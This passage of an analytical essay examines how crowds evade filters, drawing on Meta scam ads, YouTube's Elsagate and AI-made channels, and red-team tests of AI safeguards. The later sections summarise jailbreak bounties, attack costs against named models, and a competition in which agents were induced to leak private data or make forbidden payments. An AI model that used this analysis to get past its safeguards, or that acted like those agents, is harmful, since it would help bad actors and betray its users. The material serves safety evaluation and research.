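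PPC Land also reports that by the end of 2025 Google was instantly reviewing most of its Responsive Search Ads, a type of text ad, and blocking harmful ones on submission. This protects viewers better than a slower review that lets ads run in the meantime. Advertisers also learn immediately whether an ad passed, and this kind of feedback helped businesses on Instagram find the daily limit.

### How much fraud Meta accepted

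In 2025, Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters reported on internal Meta documents in which staff had projected that about 10% of the company's 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Staff also estimated that users saw 15 billion ads a day with clear signs of fraud, which brought in about $7 billion a year. That is roughly $1,280 per million views, or 160 times what Storm earned per million emails. The gap gives some idea of how much passing a filter is worth, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because an ad view has already passed the filter and many spam emails never reach anyone.

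Andy Stone, a spokesman for Meta, called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". He said that it included many legitimate ads and that the true figure was lower, but he declined to give it. He added that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

Meta's filter had flagged many of the ads as suspicious, but Meta banned advertisers only if its systems were at least 95% certain that they were committing fraud. If those estimates were accurate, about 19 of every 20 advertisers just below the threshold were frauds, and they could all keep advertising. Instead of banning them, Meta charged suspected frauds more to win its ad auctions, which raises c in the entry condition. Stone said that tests of this policy showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue.

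A small advertiser could collect at least eight flags for financial fraud before Meta blocked it, and some large ones could collect more than 500. Reuters also found that, in the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take measures that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of revenue, or about $135 million. Stone disputed that this was a hard limit. The sum included revenue lost from blocking scam ads as well as from blocking harmless ads by mistake.

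In 2024, Meta calculated that about 19% of its advertising revenue from China, more than $3 billion, came from scams and other banned ads. A dedicated team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back up to 16%. Stone said that the team had always been temporary and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had not ordered it to disband. The crackdown lasted only about half a year, too short to show whether the share would have stayed at 9%. But Meta had also lifted a freeze on new advertising agencies from China, and half of what the newly admitted agencies sold broke its rules. This explains at least part of the rebound without assuming that scammers found new ways to evade Meta's checks.

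When ads from large partner agencies in China were flagged, Meta left them running until a person had checked them, which could take days. Staff wrote that this gave scammers enough time to reach a huge audience. A measurement of the classifier alone would have counted those ads as caught. Staff also noticed that scams declined worldwide during China's Golden Week holiday, so much of the volume still depended on people working.

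Verifying advertisers' identities had a larger effect in some places. After Taiwan and Singapore made it compulsory, Meta's tests showed that scam ads dropped immediately by up to 29%. Taiwan's digital ministry reports that investment scam ads fell by 96% over a year, although it had also introduced several other measures. However, Meta's system showed many of the blocked ads to users in other countries instead, so measurements from Taiwan alone would have overestimated how much fraud the rule prevented. Meta estimated that verifying all advertisers would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue, and decided to do it only where the law required it.

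Meta also helps advertisers find ads that work. Horwitz placed test ads that promised a return of 10% a week, and they reached more than 20,000 people. Meta's AI tool suggested ten variants and offered to test them all and spend his money on whichever performed best. The tool selects ads that attract viewers, not ads that pass review, but an advertiser who uses it still benefits from many attempts without having to make them or imitate anyone.

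Rhode Island is suing Meta, alleging that it profits from scam ads and helps create them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). In another case, Meta argued that its terms of service don't promise "the impossible task of preventing a user from ever being exposed to misleading content" (MediaPost, 2026, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*). No filter of this size could achieve that, but Meta's own results in China suggest that it could have let through about half as much as it did.

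### Old tricks and unfamiliar pages

Laboratory research on evading filters often assumes a far more sophisticated adversary than the people in these records. Many published attacks find the most effective change to an item by computing gradients, which show how each small change would move the filter's score. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for such attacks in a public database of AI incidents and found none. They then obtained data from a security company whose filter detects phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the filter could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages, which human experts had to judge.

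Most of those pages were unlike anything in the filter's training data. The team closely examined a small number of the others and found techniques that were decades old. Apruzzese and colleagues attribute most of the filter's failures to "natural" changes that its developers couldn't have predicted. If so, many of the people who confused the filter were making something new for their own reasons, without looking for its errors, and the result happened to fall outside its training data. A large and varied population constantly produces such changes, whereas a red team has to think of them.

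The sample excludes any page that the filter confidently judged harmless, so it could miss a very skilful attack. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that they can't prove that nobody computes gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns filters that detect intrusions into computer networks, repeats that there is no concrete evidence that real attackers compute gradients. But it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for this claim, so it doesn't add independent evidence.

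Expertise can replace a lot of computation. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a filter with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 and the third-placed team 608, both relying only on their knowledge of the field. Lowd and Meek's simulated searches typically needed thousands, though the filters and tasks were quite different. The winning team was the last to submit, while the third-placed team was the first. Saving queries apparently took time, and that time matters more to someone who pays for labour and can query for free.

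Real filters also consist of more than a single model. Facebook's spam filter, for example, has four layers. The first layers block attacks at scale, such as a flood of test queries, and don't necessarily use machine learning. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few items reach. If each layer independently stopped 90% of attempts, only one in 10,000 would pass all four. In practice, an item that passes one layer is probably more likely than average to pass the next. Because the verdict combines several layers and is delayed, senders may get no usable feedback, or may not even know that a model has classified what they sent.

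Few laboratory studies reproduce any of this. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on attacks against machine learning. Of these, 78 considered only deep learning, three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted the attackers' working time. Such studies can therefore make a complete system look weaker than it is. They can also lead developers to focus on elaborate attacks when a cheap old one would still work.

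### Filters that hold while someone maintains them

Many independent actors do adapt quickly to a filter, as the thesis predicts, but an operator who keeps responding can stop their gains from accumulating. Sellers of Twitter accounts needed only two weeks to get half of their stock past a classifier that had caught nearly all of it. But Google's share of bad ads fell even as banned advertisers opened accounts faster, and affiliate spam in its search results was somewhat lower after a year of attempts to get around its updates. Meta halved the share of banned ads from China within months. Both companies were working on their filters during these periods.

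The amount of abuse that keeps getting past a filter then depends largely on the staff costs, lost revenue and complaints from honest users that the operator will accept. That amount can be large. If three billion people used Meta's platforms on a given day, 15 billion scam ads would average five per person. For spam and most ads, the harm grows roughly in line with the volume, so halving the volume is a real success. Halving the number of answers an AI model gives to dangerous requests would be less of a success, because a single answer can be enough to cause serious harm.

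These levels are all probably too low, because a violation is counted only if somebody recognises it. Police in Singapore gave Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at the country's users. Meta staff concluded that only 23% broke the company's rules, while the rest violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". A count of violations would omit that other 77%, however good the filter was. User reports correct only part of this undercount. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports of fraudulent messages a week, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them.

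Random samples of what users see, such as the ones Google's raters reviewed, avoid some of this bias because they don't depend on the filter or on complaints. But by the rule of three, even a sample of 10,000 views with no bad ones would be consistent with up to 30 million bad views in every 100 billion. Raters also have to recognise deceptive ads, which are designed to mislead the people who see them.

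The operator usually chooses what to measure and what to publish, and it can improve the measured result instead of fixing the problem. When regulators in Japan began searching Meta's public ad library for scams, Meta staff identified the search terms the regulators were likely to use, ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the suspicious ads they found. In one week staff found fewer than 100 such ads, and none in the last four days. Stone said that the deletions also removed the ads from Meta's platforms, so fewer scams in the library meant fewer scams overall. That is true of the deleted ads, but the searches didn't show how many scams remained under search terms that nobody had tried. Reuters found that staff called what they were managing "prevalence perception" and that Meta later used the method in other countries.

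## Children's videos on YouTube, from Elsagate to AI-made channels

Disturbing children's videos began to spread on YouTube in about 2014, in an affair the press later called Elsagate. Unlike spammers and fraudulent advertisers, many of the videos' makers may not have been trying to get anything past a filter. The videos put characters that small children love, such as Elsa from Disney's *Frozen*, Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse and Peppa Pig, in stories full of violence, injections and sexual hints. Some makers filmed people in costumes and others used cheap animation. The titles and preview pictures often looked harmless, and some of the videos reached YouTube Kids, the children's app that YouTube launched in 2015.

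### The alarm of 2017

The BBC and The New York Times both covered the videos in 2017, but *Something Is Wrong On the Internet*, by the writer and artist James Bridle (2017), focuses more on how they came to exist. According to Bridle, when a format such as unwrapping toy eggs became popular, other channels made thousands of versions and filled the titles with popular search terms. Bridle found at least 17 million versions of one nursery rhyme, "Finger Family". One version, from a channel with 170 subscribers, ranked high in a search for the rhyme. It combined the rhyme with a lesson in colours, a game in which Disney characters swap heads, and a little girl from another film who cries when the heads don't match.

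Some of the sources were much bigger, such as Toy Freaks, the 68th most popular channel on YouTube, where a father filmed his two daughters in gross-out situations. Bridle argued that thousands of small channels repeated the ideas of such hits in increasingly odd combinations. One result was a Peppa Pig video that appeared on the first page of a search for "peppa pig dentist". A kind dentist reassures Peppa in the original episode, but in this video the dentist tortures her, and she then turns into a row of dancing robots.

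Bridle could not tell which videos were made by software, which by people imitating software, and which by pranksters. An unknown share of the views also came from programs. The essay therefore describes a plausible mechanism and gives vivid examples, but includes no measurements.

### What YouTube changed

YouTube announced new measures the same month. Wright (2017) explains in *5 ways we’re toughening our approach to protect families on YouTube* that in June the company had already banned ads on videos that showed family characters behaving violently or offensively, even as satire. By November it had taken ads off 3 million videos under this rule, and it then took them off another 500,000.

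In November YouTube also began to restrict videos with family characters and adult themes to logged-in viewers over 18. It widened its rules for removing videos that endanger real children, even when their makers meant no harm, and in one week closed more than 50 channels and removed thousands of videos. That month it also closed the channel Toy Freaks. However, YouTube would more often take the ads off a disturbing cartoon or restrict it to adults than remove it.

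Enforcement grew over the next two years. YouTube removed more than 800,000 videos under its child-safety rules in the first quarter of 2019, most of them before they had ten views, and it kept updating its child-protection classifier. It also set up a three-year, $100 million fund for original children's programmes. According to Google's *Our responsibility approach to protecting kids and families on YouTube*, videos must meet a higher standard to enter YouTube Kids than to stay on the main site.

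When *YouTubers Not madeForKids* (2022) looked up the accounts behind the disturbing videos in mid-2021, only about 5% had no videos left. But the rest may have kept only harmless ones.

### Ten clicks from Peppa Pig

The most detailed measurement is in *Disturbed YouTube for Kids* (Papadamou, Papasavva and colleagues, 2019). The researchers found videos using search terms and channel names from an internet forum that collected Elsagate videos, and search terms from a forum about ordinary cartoons. They added random and popular videos for a starting set of 12,097, then followed YouTube's top ten recommendations for up to three steps, which added about 845,000 more.

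Two of the researchers and one of 76 students labelled each of roughly 5,000 videos. They called a video "disturbing" if it was aimed at children aged one to five but contained anything that would keep a film from getting the mildest American rating. Children hitting each other was enough, so some of these videos probably broke no YouTube rule. "Restricted" videos were unsuitable for anyone under 17 but not aimed at small children. The labellers agreed only moderately well, scoring 0.60 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After the team dropped the 4% of videos on which all three labellers disagreed, 4,797 remained, of which 929 were labelled disturbing.

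The team then trained a classifier on each video's title, tags, thumbnail and statistics, but not on the video itself. It chose correctly among four labels 64% of the time. When the team merged the labels into "appropriate" and "inappropriate", accuracy rose to 84.3%. That is only 12.4 percentage points better than always answering "appropriate", because 71.9% of the labelled videos were appropriate.

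To imitate a toddler, the researchers searched for a term, picked one of the top ten results at random, and then followed random recommendations for ten steps. They ran 100 of these walks for each term. The classifier found at least one inappropriate video in 3.5% of the walks that started from Elsagate terms with the suggestive words removed, and in 1.3% of those that started from terms for other children's videos.

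Most of these encounters came early in the random walk. In the team's data from Elsagate-related searches, recommendations from an inappropriate video led back to an appropriate one about 97% of the time. This gives little support to the fear that the recommender leads children to more and more inappropriate videos, although real children don't click at random and YouTube tailors its suggestions to what they have watched.

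The true chance of meeting a disturbing video was probably well above 3.5%. Papadamou and colleagues checked 300 of the 176,619 videos that the classifier had judged appropriate during the walks, and 1.6% were disturbing. At that rate, the classifier missed about 2,800 disturbing videos and found 286. It caught 89% of the disturbing videos in the labelled set but apparently only about one in ten on the walks, perhaps because many of the labelled examples came from a forum that collected blatant cases. If the missed videos were spread evenly, about 15% of ten-step walks would include one. That estimate is based on only five disturbing videos in the sample of 300, so the true figure could also be 5% or 30%.

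In May 2019 the researchers rechecked the videos they had labelled. Of the 929 disturbing ones, 20.5% were offline, compared with 9.65% of the suitable ones, though owners may have deleted some of both. YouTube had age-restricted 6.9% of the disturbing videos that remained. About three quarters of the 929 were therefore still open to everyone, on average 942 days after being posted. Papadamou and colleagues conclude that YouTube's countermeasures were too slow. But they could only collect videos that were still online, apparently in late 2018, so their sample excludes everything YouTube had removed in the 2017 crackdown.

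### The share of views that break the rules

YouTube's own measure of prevalence, the violative view rate, estimates what percentage of all views go to videos that break the site's rules. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* explains why the company counts views rather than the time a video stays up. A video that gets 100 views in a day probably does less harm than one that thousands of people watch in its first few hours.

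According to Google's *Transparency Report*, the share of YouTube views that went to videos breaking the site's rules fell from between 0.63% and 0.72% in the last quarter of 2017 to between 0.08% and 0.09% in the last quarter of 2024. More than half of that drop came in the first six months.

*YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) describes how the company arrives at these numbers. Barnett, an MIT statistician whom Google paid for the assessment, found the method sound. A classifier scores the videos, and YouTube sorts views into four bands by score, plus a fifth for videos without a score. Every day it samples several thousand views, drawing more heavily from the riskier bands, and people judge the videos. YouTube then weights the results by the size of each band. Because the sample includes videos with low scores, the estimate also covers violations that the classifier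 missed.

In Barnett's worked example, YouTube samples 4,000 views a day and the true rate is 0.2%. The daily estimate then has a standard deviation of 0.054 percentage points, compared with 0.071 for a simple random sample of the same size. Averaging over the 91 days of a quarter reduces the margin of error to about 0.01 points, which matches the margin YouTube publishes. Sampling error therefore can't explain the long decline. Reviewers' mistakes could bias the rate, and Barnett did not assess the quality of their work.

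The rate leaves out spam, which accounts for most of the channels YouTube closes. It counts a few seconds of a mildly abusive video the same as a full viewing of a terrible one. It also depends on the rules. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* notes that stricter rules on gambling in early 2025 raised the rate slightly. A site with no rules would have a rate of zero. If a frightening cartoon breaks no rule, the rate doesn't rise no matter how many toddlers watch it.

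Averaging over the whole site can also hide a problem that affects a small audience. Suppose videos for toddlers get 1% of all views, and the share of those views that go to rule-breaking videos doubles from 2% to 4%. The overall rate would rise by 0.02 percentage points, less than the midpoint of Google's range moved between the first and second quarters of 2024. The walks by Papadamou and colleagues are more informative about this kind of problem than YouTube's far larger sample, even though the classifier used in the walks was weak.

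### Getting past the filter and getting recommended

Makers of children's videos deal with an automated filter, which removes or restricts videos, and an automated recommender, which determines how many people see the rest and therefore how much the makers earn. Makers who compare view counts learn a lot about the recommender and the audience every day, but almost nothing about the filter until a video disappears. Many uploaders could therefore have become very good at getting views without looking for the filter's errors.

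Selection on views can produce odd material that nobody designed. Suppose 1% of videos contain a crying character, these get 50% more views than the rest, and makers copy existing videos in proportion to their views. Each round of copying multiplies the ratio of videos with crying to videos without it by 1.5, so after twelve rounds more than half of all videos contain crying. This can happen even if no maker knows that crying attracts viewers, or that the extra views come from toddlers who can't stop the video.

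In this example, a filter that removed a third of the crying videos before anyone saw them would cancel their advantage, since 1.5 × 2/3 = 1. If it removed the same videos a month later, after they had collected most of their views and other makers had copied them, it would change very little. A mediocre filter that acts immediately may therefore do more against this sort of selection than an excellent one that acts late, but only if it treats crying as a reason for removal.

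Strange videos can also arise without any selection. Bridle recalls an online shop that offered T-shirts with slogans about rape and violence because someone had fed an unchecked list of verbs into a program. Perhaps nobody ever bought one. When a program makes thousands of combinations and no one looks at them, some will be horrible, whether or not they sell.

The measurements don't show which of these processes mattered more. Toy Freaks was popular, and others copied it. But among the Elsagate-related videos that Papadamou and colleagues labelled, the suitable ones had substantially more views than the disturbing ones. If viewers and the recommender had favoured videos because they were disturbing, the disturbing ones should have had more views. YouTube may have removed the most-watched disturbing videos before the team collected its data, or children may have watched anything with Elsa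 in it, in which case the disturbing parts were a by-product of careless mass production.

### Was there much of a filter to evade?

A simpler rival explanation is that YouTube had no clear rule against these cartoons and did little to enforce the rules it had, so their makers had nothing to get past. If so, Elsagate resulted from neglect and reveals little about how well a crowd searches for ways past a filter.

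YouTube's records of failed uploads could show whether makers were evading a filter or faced little filtering. If they were evading one, the videos that survived should differ from the removed ones on whatever the filter measured, and makers should have changed their videos soon after each time it became stricter. If there was little filtering, the surviving videos would look much like first attempts. YouTube could also run its 2016 filter on the old videos. High scores would mean that the company had seen the problem and tolerated it. Low scores would mean that the filter could not detect the problem, but they would not show whether anyone had evaded it on purpose.

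Those records aren't public, but what is public mostly favours neglect. The age limit for family characters in adult situations was new in November 2017. YouTube had by then identified 3 million videos it considered unfit for advertising under the June rule, so finding such videos was evidently not the main obstacle. The makers weren't hiding much either. Among the labelled Elsagate-related videos, 82.6% of those with "spiderman" in the title were disturbing. (The share on the whole site would have been lower, because the sample came from searches designed to find such videos.)

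The violative view rate suggests the same conclusion. It fell by more than half within six months of the crackdown and did not rise again, whereas the sellers of fake Twitter accounts recovered half their success in two weeks. However, the rate covers the whole site, and most videos there were unrelated to Elsagate.

There are some signs of evasion, but uploaders who weren't thinking about the filter would have had reasons to do the same things. Papadamou and colleagues found that disturbing videos often had innocent preview pictures and used the same tags as harmless ones. The disturbing videos also had a higher proportion of likes, which the team took as a sign of manipulation. Even without a filter, a cheerful picture attracts children, popular tags bring in searches, and likes may improve a video's ranking.

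For the period before 2018, there is much stronger evidence that uploaders were optimising for views than that they were trying to get past a filter. This should give developers little reassurance. A red team that tested in 2016 whether YouTube's filter enforced YouTube's rules might have reported good results and still missed the whole problem, because it would have been testing against the rules as written.

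### AI-made channels

By 2025 YouTube's rules forbade targeting children with unsuitable material, but AI tools had made such videos far cheaper to produce. Android Authority's *Cats, Minions, and body horror* (2025) summarises a WIRED investigation, published in May of that year, of channels that used AI to make gory cartoons with cute characters. One channel, Go Cat, advertised itself as fun for children, but its videos showed kittens watching gunmen shoot their parents, and Minions (the yellow creatures from the *Despicable Me* films) turning into monsters in nuclear waste. YouTube pointed to its rules. Android Authority notes that bots may have inflated the view counts.

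Closing a channel does not stop the people who have already copied it. TechIssuesToday reports that after YouTube removed a channel of AI-made cats, a user who searched for the same phrase found dozens of imitations. The number comes from a single forum comment, which is weak evidence, but Bridle described the same pattern eight years earlier.

YouTube also still missed some obvious cases through neglect. 404 Media's *AI-Generated YouTube Channel Uploaded Nothing But Videos of Women Being Shot* describes a channel, not aimed at children, that was named for exactly what it showed. The videos had a watermark in the corner showing that they were made with Google's own video generator. YouTube removed the channel after 404 Media asked about it. Uploaders don't need a distributed search to get past a filter that misses a channel this easy to identify.

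The largest recent network also did little to disguise itself. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) traces 26 channels that mixed real news about the war in Ukraine and other conflicts with invented events. Together they had nearly two million subscribers and over 1.8 billion views, and one channel accounted for more than half the views. The smallest had 13 subscribers. On at least one channel, the video descriptions still contained a chatbot's suggestions for improving the text.

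The channels in this network probably did not act independently. Several posted nearly identical videos, some with another channel's branding still in them, and eight channels stopped posting and resumed at the same times. DFRLab considers the network coordinated, and it may have a single operator.

Its behaviour still shows selection for views. Several channels covered Armenia and Azerbaijan in mid-2025, then switched to Ukraine together, and some later moved on to Iran. DFRLab finds this consistent with testing which conflicts attract the most viewers, though some of the changes also followed the news. One operator with 26 channels can run such tests deliberately, without waiting for strangers to copy one another. Some channels disappeared during the investigation, while new ones with the same features appeared. When DFRLab published its findings in March 2026, 23 of the 26 were still active.

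YouTube had meanwhile become stricter with the biggest AI channels. Gizchina's *YouTube Removes Major “AI Slop” Channels After Study Reveals Billions of Views* (2026) reports that 16 of the 100 most-subscribed AI channels, including two of the top five, were gone or empty by late January. In April, Fortune (2026) covered a letter from some 200 organisations about AI-made videos and children. Rachel Franz of the children's advocacy group Fairplay told the magazine that such videos escalated problems YouTube already had with children. She wanted the company to change the design that keeps children watching, which is a complaint more about the recommender than the filter.

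### Removing channels by the cluster

A filter that judges one video at a time is at a disadvantage against a producer who can keep making variations. Google addresses this with the cluster system by Mathur and colleagues, which groups accounts that seem to have one controller. The system also looks for content with a common template, such as the same story structure in different words, and for uploads faster than a human could sustain. If it finds both, a language model rates the channels.

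Grouping channels into clusters makes superficial changes less useful, because a hundred differently worded videos can still share a template. An owner who is caught can also lose every channel in the cluster at once. When a new video generator comes out, the team can retrain a small add-on to the language model instead of the whole model, which should shorten the time that new tricks go undetected.

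According to one abstract of the paper, the system closed 130,000 channels in 50,000 clusters on a major video platform in six months. The clusters averaged 2.6 channels, so most were much smaller than the network DFRLab found. If the platform is YouTube, which the paper doesn't specify, 130,000 is only between 1% and 2% of the channels it would close in six months at the rate of 4.8 million a quarter.

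Another abstract of the same paper describes only a test on 16,250 candidate channels a week and the "triage" of clusters, not their closure. The estimates of reviewers' time saved also differ, from about 83 hours in the first abstract to over 1,100 hours a week in the second. The count of 130,000 is therefore best treated as Google's statement about a system whose actual use remains unclear.

The paper reports that fewer than 1% of decisions were overturned. Fstoppers' *How a Google Machine Terminated 130,000 AI Slop YouTube Channels* points out that 1% of 50,000 clusters would still be 500, and that the figure omits owners who never appealed or who appealed and lost. Legitimate media companies also use templates, shared equipment and fixed upload schedules. A company flagged by mistake loses all its channels, and winning an appeal doesn't bring back the audience it lost in the meantime.

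The method targets coordinated accounts, so it may miss independent imitators. In *The Synthetic Gap*, Mathur and colleagues also acknowledge that the signals for detecting coordination often miss cases. The companion system they describe there also looks for videos that violate the spirit of a rule but not its wording, as many of the Elsagate cartoons would have in 2016. They report that early use of this system has sped up investigations, but give no figures. For shock and gore under child safety, the category closest to Elsagate, the cluster paper gives figures for automatic approval but none for automatic removal.

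## Organised tests of AI safeguards by laboratories, crowds and machines

The records of spam, advertising and children's videos leave out most of the people who tried something, failed and gave up. A developer that organises its own test can log every attempt. Anthropic has run such tests on several versions of one safeguard, first with invited testers, then with anyone who visited a website, and most recently with an automated system built on its model Claude.

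Anthropic calls the safeguard Constitutional Classifiers. In the original design, one filter checks the user's request and another checks the model's answer as it is generated, and either can stop the exchange. Language models wrote training examples for both filters, following a "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden content. The filters are meant to block detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Building such a weapon takes many steps, and a non-expert would need reliable answers at nearly all of them, so the tests focus on universal jailbreaks rather than single harmful answers.

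### 183 testers and a very strict filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first of these tests, a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for each qualifying weakness they report. Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people. Of these, 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the filter blocked them at least three times. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the test over two months. Anthropic usually says "over 3,000" because the 90% confidence interval runs from 3,242 to 7,417 hours.

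The testers had to get answers to ten forbidden questions with a single technique. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an answer from a model without safeguards. Testers could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the questions they got answered. They knew the general design of the system. For most of the programme, they could also submit a report, learn which of its answers had counted, and try once more.

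None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five, and the best tester answered six across all their reports combined. Someone with a 60% chance of a good answer at each step would get through ten independent steps about 0.6% of the time. Real steps probably aren't independent, because a technique that works for one question will often work for the next, so the true chance could be much higher.

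Many of the highest-scoring reports gained their points more by exploiting the grading than by getting past the filter, so the scores probably overstate how much useful information got out. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to a programming error that let some text through after the filter had flagged it. Outsiders could have benefited from that error, but a test of the classifier alone would have missed it.

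The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have released it in that form. None of the 183 testers found a universal jailbreak, but by the rule of three, that result is consistent with up to 1.6% of such people (3/183) being able to find one in the time they had.

### Nearly 14,000 visitors in a week

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to defeat a version of the safeguard that covered chemical weapons. The company's blog post about both tests, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 13,960 people spent over 10,000 hours on it in more than 800,000 chats. The demo had eight questions, or levels, and 339 people passed at least one. Those 339 accounted for about 3,700 of the hours and more than 300,000 of the chats.

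Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, so Anthropic would have reported another clean result if it had closed the demo then. Four participants passed all eight on the sixth and seventh days. One of them, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak, and another had one that Anthropic considered borderline. Anthropic had announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day and eventually paid the four a total of $55,000.

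The tests differed in too many other ways to conclude that the larger group found what the smaller one had missed. The questions were different, and the demo probably used a much more lenient filter, since Anthropic had by then built a version that refused only 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary traffic than the model did by itself. An automatic grader told demo participants whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas most bounty testers got one round of feedback per report. Anthropic points out that a real criminal would get no such verdict and would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked. The company also left the filter unchanged all week so that participants could keep working on the same target. In normal operation, it could have investigated people who kept triggering the filter and fixed weaknesses as it found them.

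The results of the two tests differ by little more than chance would produce between identical tests. A random sample of 183 of the 339 successful visitors would have missed the one team with a universal jailbreak 46% of the time. That team was 0.3% of the 339, and the four who passed every level were 1.2%, both within the 1.6% limit from the earlier bounty. The bounty's testers also spent more time, about 26 hours each compared with 11 for the 339.

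The other 13,621 visitors, almost 98% of the total, spent more than 6,000 hours without passing any level. Many were presumably just curious, since they stayed for less than half an hour on average. This supports the view that a crowd is much weaker than its size suggests. But Anthropic could not have known beforehand which four participants would pass every level, and opening the demo to everyone was a way to find them. A large population can therefore be dangerous even if nearly all its members fail, because it is more likely to include a few very capable people.

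### Newer filters and very small counts

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports the results of bounties on four later systems. The oldest checks requests and answers separately, as the original design did. The others judge each answer together with its request, which makes some disguises easier to detect. To save computing power, the two newest run their most computationally demanding classifier only on suspicious exchanges.

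The testers again tried to get answers to eight questions with one technique, for maximum rewards of between $25,000 and $35,000. Cunningham and colleagues call a technique "high-risk" if it gets answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. In the table, a jailbreak is universal if it gets answers to all eight with at least that much detail.

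| System | Testers' queries | High-risk finds | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Production filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

The production filter, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, had the lowest rate of high-risk finds, at one in 198,000 queries, and refused about one ordinary query in 2,000. That low refusal rate makes it much more practical than a prototype that refused 44% of traffic.

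It is less certain how much more robust the production filter is than the other three systems, because the estimate rests on a single find. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk finds on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. At the two-stage filter's rate, they would produce one or none about half the time. So the production filter is probably better than the oldest system, but the bounty results don't show whether it is better than its immediate predecessor. These figures are also calculated as if the queries were independent, but a tester may use thousands of them on one idea. Anthropic also changed the test for the last two systems by replacing four of the questions, giving testers sample questions with their marking schemes, and paying more for universal jailbreaks and less for narrower ones.

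A test can find no universal jailbreaks even when some exist, as happened with the two-stage filter. Well-rewarded testers in the bounty made 569,000 queries without finding one. At the oldest system's rate, that many queries would have produced about three, so the result was good evidence of progress. Yet Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks in the same filter, with substantial effort and automated tools. In this case, specialists with better tools found the weaknesses, rather than a larger crowd.

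The tester who made the production filter's one high-risk find reported spending 30 hours on it, but all the testers together spent an estimated 1,736 hours. Thirty hours is roughly how long the search takes someone who turns out to have the right idea. The total is a better guide to how soon a population will make such a find, because it includes the time spent by testers who didn't have the right idea. If 10,000 people with similar skills each spent one hour a week on the filter, they would reach 1,736 hours in just over a day.

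### Expert time and attackers' costs

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, measures how long its own experts need to find jailbreaks. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the institute reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. But the time its experts needed to find one for biological misuse rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, Davies says the time rose from 10 minutes to seven hours over six months, presumably for the same two models.

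Davies also reports that the experts needed five hours to get past safeguards against biological misuse, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Developers have evidently put most of their effort into the dangers they consider most serious. A model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks, so a developer can't count on its safeguards improving just because its models do. Models whose weights anyone can download were 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones.

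Seven hours is a big improvement on 10 minutes and will put off people who are only mildly interested, but it is still just one working day. If an expert's time costs $200 an hour, the search costs $1,400 instead of about $33, and a seller who takes in $6,000 for a bypass, as in the earlier example, still makes a good profit. The institute's figure is the time professionals took to reach their first success. It doesn't measure how many people outside have that much skill, or how long a bypass will last once they use it.

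The government's announcement of the report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, notes that protection varies between companies. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI measured this variation by testing four leading models under identical conditions and estimating how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimate was less than $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests.

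The four results are much easier to compare than Anthropic's successive bounties because the test conditions were identical. The $300 can also be used directly in the entry condition, so an attack on either of the weaker models is worthwhile for anyone who values the result at more than that. Actors with no fixed target will try the weakest model first, just as the criminals described by Florêncio and Herley ignore a method when an easier one pays as much. A strong safeguard may therefore attract few attempts because a competitor's is weaker, and attempts could rise if the competitor's improves, even if the safeguard itself stays the same.

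### Open competitions

Larger public contests have mostly tested AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks such as sending emails or buying things. In 2025 the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a competition to make agents break their rules. Participants made 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models, and more than 60,000 succeeded, or about one in 30. Techniques that worked on one model often worked on others. Typical violations were disclosing private data or making a forbidden payment, so the success rate is weak evidence of how a dedicated filter for weapons questions would perform. The results do suggest that members of a crowd can have many successful attacks to copy when the target is only moderately well defended.

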